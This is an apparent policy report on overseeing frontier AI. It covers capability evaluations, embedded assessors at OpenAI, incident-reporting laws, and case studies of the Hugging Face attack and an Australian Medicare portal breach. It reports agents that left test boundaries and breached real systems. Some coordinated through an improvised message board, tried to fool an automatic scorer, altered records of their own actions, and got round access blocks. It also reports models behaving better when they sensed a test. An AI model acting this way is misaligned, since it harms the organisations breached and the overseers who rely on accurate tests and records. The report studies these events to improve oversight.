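Computing thresholds leave gaps in all these laws. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that the Chinese company had released its V3.2 model without publishing any pre-release safety tests. Outsiders could not tell whether DeepSeek had skipped the tests or withheld the results. A law like California's would probably not have helped, because DeepSeek's published figures for V3, the model V3.2 builds on, imply about 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the EU's. Transformer thought V3.2 was unlikely to be dangerous, but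 the same gap would exist for a more efficient successor that was dangerous. The Reason Foundation likes the narrow scope of California's law but says the law's value depends on whether the state keeps updating its definition of "frontier".

### How a capability evaluation works

Much of what companies disclose comes from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous. To find out whether a model could break into a company's network, for example, evaluators first decide what level of ability would worry them, such as finishing in an hour what takes a skilled attacker a week. Then they build practice networks with known weaknesses and give the model the tools an attacker would have. They run it many times, record how far it gets and compare the results with those of human experts. They often test a version with reduced safeguards, so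 that refusals do not hide what it can do.

Evaluation methods have had to change as models became agents. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated a model like a chatbot, by asking it questions as a user would. The setting and the tools matter much more for an agent.

Outside testers can find problems that the developer has missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that in 2025 the American testing centre, then called CAISI, found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The testers first thought that an attacker could not exploit the flaws, and had they stopped there, they would have wrongly reported them as harmless. After further work, they combined the flaws with another weakness to produce an attack that succeeded about half the time.

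Companies have usually decided how much of this work the public sees. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside groups early versions of o3 as well as release candidates. It reports their findings "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI judges what is relevant.

### Why a pass proves little

Hard, realistic tasks are expensive to build, so evaluators often have only a few. If a model fails all 20 tasks in a test, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could still be almost 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a success rate above 1%, evaluators would need about 300 consecutive failures. Even a low success rate can be dangerous when an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts.

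A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception and sabotage, records in *Scheming research* that it declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to Anthropic's report on the model, it often remarked in its written reasoning during preliminary tests that someone was testing it, and Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's real tendencies without many more experiments. Declining was more useful than publishing a reassuring result, but a buyer or an official who wanted to know whether the model was safe still had no answer.

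Evaluators can also underestimate a model by giving it poor instructions or tools. GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, for example, depended heavily on the software used to run the model. A criminal group with time and money might find a better setup than an evaluator who has only a week. For all these reasons, tests are much better at showing that a model can do something dangerous than at showing that it can't.

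Another problem is that evaluators have often received a model only shortly before its public release, when its developer may already have been using it for months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and what staff do after an alarm. No test of the finished model would reveal either. Apollo wanted to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the course of the July attack supports it.

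### When the test does the damage

Evaluators test whether a model can attack computer systems by letting it try. If they have not sealed off the test properly, the attack can reach real systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had reported models acting beyond the boundaries of their tests. It blamed a combination of the test setup and the increased capability of recent models. The week before, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

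OpenAI told CBS News that "every major AI lab" had identified the same challenge (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). It told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* stresses that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

More outside testing creates a risk that the surveys of experts did not ask about. Every additional tester is another place where a capable model may run with weakened safeguards, and a small non-profit may not be able to contain it as well as its developer can. Testing on the developer's premises avoids copying the model, but the developer then controls the conditions of the test. Wherever the test takes place, someone with the authority to stop it has to watch it while it runs.

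Anna August, a professional AI auditor, argues in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026) that independent audits should cover companies' testing environments as well as their released products. Outsiders now generally depend on the goodwill of an AI system's developers to learn about its failures. August reports that OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks before anyone outside the company heard of the July attack.

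### The four groups inside OpenAI

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with continuing access to its systems or staff. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same and give them "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four groups.

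| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run; narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
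| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors can see material that outsiders rarely get. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI is offering them source code, training data, monitoring systems, partly trained versions of models and conversations with researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo Research plans to look for sabotage by the models during training, in tests and while OpenAI's staff use them, and to check whether a model's reasoning would reveal it, according to the group's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so just because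 the information is unfavourable.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the group's access to OpenAI's models. From early December, Transluce staff can work with a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves each team member and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It controls the wording of its report, although OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

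The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious of these restrictions. In *AI 2027*, the public has never used the model that escapes control. If Transluce found something similar, the board's committee would learn of it, but the ban would keep it from the public.

### Whether this is "employee-like access"

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem to have permission to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said interviews help outside researchers discover what they have overlooked (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio).

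OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and ask the company to confirm things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI has a fair case for some limits. Slack messages contain trade secrets and personal matters, and an outside group could leak them or lose them to hackers. But OpenAI's own employees pose the same risks, and Altman made his promise knowing that. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that OpenAI has set different terms for each group. The critics worry that a company that negotiates the scope of every inspection can keep each inspector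 away from whatever it least wants to show.

By early December, Apollo, one of the assessors, was complaining too. It had previously called the pilot an ambitious first step. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, then said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale doubt that Apollo can reach a definitive result on those terms.

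In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Anthropic's proposal centred on that check. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted teams that could "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". This is a broader job than studying a model or a set of tests, because assessors would also have to examine the company's decisions, such as why managers approved a release after a worrying result. One could judge both companies' programmes by whether their assessors see such decisions and may publish what they find. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, would require frontier developers to have embedded evaluators, and OpenAI supports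 it.

Even with full access to a large company, a small team of inspectors would struggle to analyze all the material reliably. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit had this difficulty on a smaller scale when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones reports that they had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports often left out key details or were wrong.

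### Employees who want to report a problem

Employees often know where an outside inspector should look, so the rules on whom they may talk to affect how well an inspection works. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or managers and colleagues who have the power to investigate. An engineer in another department who notices a problem must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

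The EU's whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protect a wider group that includes contractors and former employees as well as current staff.

SB 53's list of people to whom an employee may report does not include embedded assessors. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo does not fill that gap. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors have to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These rules may prevent rumours from appearing as findings, but they would also discourage an employee who wanted to speak without the company's knowledge.

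OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers. Mowshowitz says the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information-sharing during outside safety work, and leaves open whether the dismissals were justified. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He says the company wants to "quietly walk back" Altman's promise. The dismissals could make other employees more cautious about talking to an assessor, even if they don't know who is right.

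### Who pays the inspectors

Inspectors whose income depends on the company they inspect have a reason to be lenient. Over time this can lead to capture, where an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the way auditors are paid can matter. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and three other economists found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. The economists changed the rules for a random group of factories. Each got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that somebody might repeat the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and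 the factories cut their pollution. Repeating an AI assessment would be harder, because pollution is easier to measure than a model's goals, but AI auditors could be paid in the same way.

Transluce is accepting no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI is providing computing power, equipment and desks. The prospect of future work is a harder tie to remove, since the two intend to carry out a larger assessment in early 2027 but have not settled its terms. Transluce could lose that work if its first report causes a quarrel. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's project looks more like contract work than an independent check, and OpenAI says openly that its own researchers are the main audience.

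The small number of experts also causes conflicts of interest. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives confidential reports under SB 53. A fourth works for Transluce. This shows how hard it would be to find a qualified assessor with no past or future employer in the industry, though it doesn't show that any of them was biased, and California benefits from hiring someone who knows the law well. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and "cool off periods", which help, although a long one could also discourage good researchers from becoming assessors.

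### A self-regulator like FINRA

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a joint standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed it in a July 2026 essay, according to Rubio-Licht. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Fees from member firms pay for most of FINRA's work.

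Such a body could deal with several weaknesses of OpenAI's pilots. It could set the same terms for every company, pay assessors from a common fund and assign them itself, so that no developer could replace a critical assessor with a friendlier one. Industry funding could also let it pay higher salaries than a government institute. Under Elon Musk's alternative, rival companies would test each other's models. Those testers would also be experts, but they would be judging competitors and learning their secrets.

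FINRA has power because the law generally requires firms that sell securities to the public to join it, and lets it fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. An AI body without similar legal backing could lose any member that disliked a result. DeepSeek and other foreign developers might never join.

FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years without exposing his fraud, which he ran through an advisory business largely outside their jurisdiction. An AI inspector allowed to examine only one training run could similarly miss a problem outside it.

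### Who can act on a bad result

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour on their own. She warns that an evaluation can become a "checkbox exercise" unless somebody also sets standards, reports failed checks to the right people and makes companies fix the problems. American developers still mostly decide for themselves whether to release a model. Under SB 53, a company can be punished for breaking its own framework, but it does not have to pass an outside test before releasing a model.

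On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The unfair competition claim carries a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation, which is tiny for a company of OpenAI's size, but a court order could matter far more. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he calls unlawful, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also says the full extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent. OpenAI responds that he is singling it out for an industry-wide problem and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

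A lawsuit takes years and usually begins after the damage is done. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can delay a release, and it will receive Transluce's full findings. Transluce can argue its case to the committee but cannot stop OpenAI from releasing a model or using it internally.

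## Reporting incidents and learning from them

Incident reporting is meant to produce lessons much sooner than a lawsuit can. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorisation, and a near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not. Experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues endorsed reporting both, but lawmakers have imposed much narrower duties.

### From an event to a lesson

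Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to collect public health statistics. The agent finds a password left on a website, uses it to log in to a hospital's private server, copies nothing of value and returns to its task.

A reporting rule has to make clear whether this event counts. A rule limited to deaths, injuries and large losses would exclude it, while one covering any unauthorised action would include it along with thousands of trivial events. Somebody also has to notice what happened. The developer has records of the agent's actions, but the hospital may see only an unusual login, and one of the developer's engineers may know about the problem before any manager does. A good system therefore accepts reports from the developer, the hospital and individual engineers.

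The hospital needs to be told first, so that it can change the password. A public body also needs to know, so that it can compare the event with reports from other developers. A short notice within a day or two, followed by a full account some weeks later, would suit both. When the reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. If it starts only when the developer decides that an event qualifies, a slow internal review can delay the report for weeks.

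The password and the hospital's name should stay secret, but the public body can still publish the general pattern. An investigator then has to find out whether the agent's training rewarded this behaviour and whether anyone saw a warning. The developer knows the most about this and has the most to lose. Other developers need the lesson in a form they can act on, such as advice to test whether their own agents use passwords they find. Somebody should later check whether they followed it.

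### Why companies keep near misses to themselves

Near misses often have the same causes as disasters, but they are more common and less harmful to learn from. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale group found about 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings in September.

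OpenAI already knew about the episode. The company later said it had not disclosed the episode because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had reported before, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The posts did little damage, so not calling them a security incident is defensible. But an outside expert who had heard about the wiki in the spring might have asked which other websites the agents could reach, some weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

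Companies have strong reasons not to report incidents. A report can frighten customers, invite a lawsuit or make a company look worse than a competitor that reports nothing. OpenAI gave California's attorney general its count of more than 80 losses of control, and the figure soon appeared in press coverage of his lawsuit. Other developers may conclude that it is safer not to count their own incidents. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also disclosed incidents months late.

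On 16 September OpenAI published its rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six cases. Any employee can flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment teams decide whether to disclose it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but it set no deadline for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI acknowledged that the Hugging Face attack would have been a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The fixed deadlines therefore apply to the cases where delay matters least. OpenAI describes the framework as a first step towards industry-wide standards, and says it is working on a way to report incidents to the American government.

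### How aviation handles mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

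The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to a body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over handling the reports. It still runs the scheme, which is called the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers describe what went wrong. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, alert anyone who needs to act and publish many of the accounts in a database. The FAA has agreed not to use the reports to punish people. It also generally waives the penalty for an accidental breach of the rules if the person reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

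The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and can demand evidence, but it cannot write aviation rules or fine an airline. Congress made it fully independent in 1975, which matters because investigators sometimes have to blame the regulator. The board accepts technical experts from the airline and the manufacturer but excludes their lawyers and insurers, and it writes the conclusions itself. It also makes recommendations, and the Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days to those addressed to it. Courts cannot admit the board's report as evidence in a claim for damages, so companies have less reason to fight over its wording.

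Much of this would work for AI. Engineers could report problems in confidence to a body with no power to punish anyone. An independent board could investigate serious incidents without a developer's invitation. The NTSB's way of using company experts would also suit AI, because few outsiders understand how a particular company trains its models.

Anonymity would be much harder to protect in AI than in aviation. A report about a confused landing could come from any of thousands of crews, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and their competitors could often guess which one a report described. The FAA's leniency also suits people better than companies. A pilot who makes an honest mistake deserves it, but a developer that ignored warnings for weeks should not escape a penalty by promptly reporting the resulting incident. Lawmakers could protect employees who report incidents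 and reduce, but not waive, the fine for a company that comes forward.

Airlines cannot hide a crash, and flight recorders preserve a standard set of evidence. An AI incident may leave traces only in the developer's own records, so it can remain unknown until the developer looks for it. But once investigators have those records, they can read an agent's written reasoning and rerun the test, neither of which is possible with a pilot who died in a crash. Lessons from AI incidents also go out of date sooner, because developers replace models within months, while airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades. The most useful reports would therefore be about things that new models share with old ones, such as training methods and monitoring.

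### Three laws compared

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident". Unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. Loss of control of a model also counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts too, but the law reserves that term for very large disasters. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A foreign government could therefore steal a company's best model without triggering a report, provided nobody was killed or injured.

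The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, the report only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The section does not require the developer to explain the cause or tell the victim.

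New York's RAISE Act uses a similar definition but sets a deadline of 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets specific deadlines for developers that signed it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must then send regular updates, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

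| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury in certain cases, catastrophic harm, dangerous deception of the developer | Largely the same as California | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Time allowed | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
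| Clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that an incident occurred | learns that its model was involved |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's financial regulator | The European AI Office |

The European definition is broader, but the AI Act generally exempts research and testing of models that are not yet on the market. A company could argue that an incident during its own tests is exempt, although the code expects developers to manage risks before release too. Most governments have even less, since only six of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference's survey had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

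In California, the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests. State officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other agencies, though CalMatters (2025) reports that these versions may omit whatever companies call trade secrets. The Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary without company names, with the first due on 1 January 2027. It must also review developers' reports, but the law's reporting section doesn't require it to investigate them or warn other developers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences a report will have.

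### What federal law lacks

No general federal law requires AI developers to report incidents. A 2022 law on cyberattacks directs the government to make operators of critical infrastructure report serious attacks within 72 hours, but this puts the duty on the victims, who may not know that an AI agent was responsible. CAISI cannot demand reports, and no federal body investigates AI incidents as the NTSB investigates aviation accidents. These gaps could also weaken the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September, because the US government can share only the incidents it knows about.

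Two bills from 2024, the Secure AI Act in the Senate and the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act in the House, would have made a modest start. Both relied largely on voluntary reports, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. After the November 2026 elections, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, saw signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress might win large majorities in both parties, though he was less sure of this than of support for stricter export controls.

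President Trump opposes binding AI regulation and could veto such a bill. By Wiblin's count, Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. Even if they all voted to override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin suggests that committees start by questioning company staff under oath, which requires no new law. A federal reporting law could reduce paperwork, because SB 53 lets developers follow a federal rule instead if California judges it at least as strict as its own.

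### Who knew what about the Hugging Face attack

In OpenAI's own account, its staff saw signs of trouble three times before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What people knew or did |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Security staff trace an alert to agents in a hacking test and advise that the test can continue |
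| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken over an internal software service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face without OpenAI's knowledge |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert reveals unusual activity inside OpenAI, but staff see no link to Hugging Face |
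| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence of the link and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner to some of these early signals. It says the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not understand in early July that the agents' messages to each other were important.

On 6 July OpenAI told the maker of the internal software about the flaw that OpenAI's agents had used. Software companies have a well-practised routine for reporting flaws, so a fix can reach every customer. There was no such routine for telling Anthropic or Google about the more unusual discovery, that agents had begun to work together to get around the limits of a test.

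Two detailed accounts were published on 26 August, one by OpenAI and one by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that the agents wanted to cheat by finding the test's solutions online. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could fool it. Other developers who had only OpenAI's explanation might concentrate on keeping answers out of reach, which would not remove the motive that the outsiders found.

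The outside investigators had good access to evidence, including about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. But OpenAI set the period they could examine, which began on 26 June and so excluded the warning in May. The investigation also did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident or its planned fixes. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important beyond what they note in the text. They took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

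Wijk and colleagues also say they worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. The NTSB does not have this problem, because an investigator with a legal right of access does not need to be invited.

METR has since asked for more thorough investigations that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether a company's planned fixes address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts sooner, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Some of those facts are still missing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish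 the instructions it gave the agents.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government website, and retrieved data that was not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. (An early report, KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), puts the breach a month too late, on 18 July.)

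Neither Australia nor OpenAI noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI found it when searching the records of billions of earlier agent runs, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. OpenAI told Australia 29 days later. The company says it spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

At 2.42am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at a mailbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked the mailbox once a day, and it was prone to hoaxes, as the minister responsible conceded in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The agency's security team found the email almost 36 hours later, on Friday afternoon, and started checking the reported flaw on Monday. On Tuesday 15 September it confirmed the flaw,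 told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity, and took the portal offline.

The agency rated the incident "low" in impact. This was reasonable for an ordinary cyberattack, because the portal held no personal records, but the agency did not account for how the agent had repeatedly met blocks and found a way around them without being asked to. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles compared the portal to a garden with a low fence and said he was concerned that the agent had climbed it without being told to.

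The minister's advisers heard about the breach on 17 September. The next day, one of them read about OpenAI's new disclosure framework and wondered whether the company was about to publish the Medicare case. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email. Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it the same day, after an adviser asked whether anyone had told it. Officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. Two days later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public. He said Sam Altman had accepted that OpenAI's procedures were not good enough.

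### What the deadlines would have changed

The table applies the American and European deadlines to both cases. It assumes that each rule covers each event, which is generous.

| Deadline | Takeover of OpenAI's internal software, found 5 July | Link to Hugging Face, found 20 July | Medicare breach, documented by 12 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York) | 8 July | 23 July | 15 August |
| 5 days (EU code, for cybersecurity breaches) | 10 July | 25 July | 17 August |
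| 15 days (California) | 20 July | 4 August | 27 August |
| What OpenAI did | Told the software's maker on 6 July | Told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July | Emailed Services Australia on 10 September |

Once OpenAI knew about its link to Hugging Face, it acted faster than any of these deadlines would have required. A report on the near miss of 5 July would have been much more useful, because under the New York or European deadline it would have been due before the break-in of 11–13 July. Somebody would still have had to read it quickly, understand it and persuade OpenAI to stop the tests it had resumed on 7 July. OpenAI stopped them on 20 July and later paused some of its training.

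It is doubtful that SB 53 covered even the attack. Nobody was injured, so the deception category is the most plausible fit. The agents looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in about 7% of the records they examined. But the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that this differs from deceiving the company. The reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

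In the Medicare case, a reporting deadline would have brought the news forward by two to almost four weeks. None of these rules would have shortened the almost eight weeks in which OpenAI did not notice the breach, because that depends on how closely a developer monitors its agents. A report to California or New York also might not have reached Australia. Singer and colleagues expect many governments to want incident reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders, but the harm here was slight. Australia, which plans AI safety legislation for 2027, would need a rule that covers unauthorised access even when it causes little harm. It could also require developers to tell the owner of an affected system directly, and give them a contact who answers at night and at weekends.

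### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database had indexed 1,361 incidents by the first half of 2026. Stanford University's AI Index, which uses this database, counted 233 for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. The OECD's monitor uses software to find cases in news stories, and its totals are much higher. The two databases use different definitions and methods, so adding their figures together or comparing them directly would be misleading.

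Incident counts also depend on who records the incidents. The French researcher Damien Charlotin tracks court cases in which someone relied on material that AI had invented, such as citations of non-existent rulings. In 2026 his database was growing by five or six cases a day. Lawyers are probably no more careless with AI than other professionals, but judges explain their decisions in public documents that a researcher can search. A doctor who notices an invented reference may delete it without reporting it.

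For the same reason, a rising count does not necessarily mean that AI is becoming more dangerous. Suppose the number of incidents falls from 1,000 to 800 in a year, while the share reported rises from 10% to 25%. The count would double, from 100 to 200. When OpenAI published its six reports in September 2026, the oldest case was from October 2025, so a database that used publication dates would show a sudden rise in incidents in September that never took place. In aviation, NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years of its system and now receives about 20 times as many, but flying on American airlines has become far safer.

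A growing count could still reflect growing danger, since developers now run far more agents, and more capable ones. To tell whether it does, analysts would need to know how many agents were running, how serious each incident was and whether the developer or somebody else had found it. Delays are easier to compare. OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face break-in about a week after the break-in ended, and told Hugging Face the same day. With the Medicare portal, it took up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least 29 more to send an email.

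## Warning thresholds and plans for an emergency

An if-then commitment is a promise by a company or government to take a named action if an AI system crosses a named threshold. It allows them to act before an accident, while an incident report may only help prevent the next one. People who doubt that AI will ever become dangerous enough to cross the threshold can support the commitment because they expect it will never have to be carried out. Those who expect the danger soon can support it because the decision is made in advance, so nobody has to fight over it at the last minute.

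### What the promise has to contain

Suppose a developer wants to stop its models from helping an amateur make a biological weapon. It first sets a capability threshold, such as the ability to guide someone with basic training through making a known pathogen. It then needs a test that shows when a model has reached that level, and a planned action, such as not releasing the model until it reliably refuses to help. Somebody must also have the authority to order that action even if it delays a profitable product.

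Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all written thresholds of this kind into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three abilities: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. The framework covers only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treats mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The framework therefore leaves out a harm that worries many people who doubt existential risk.

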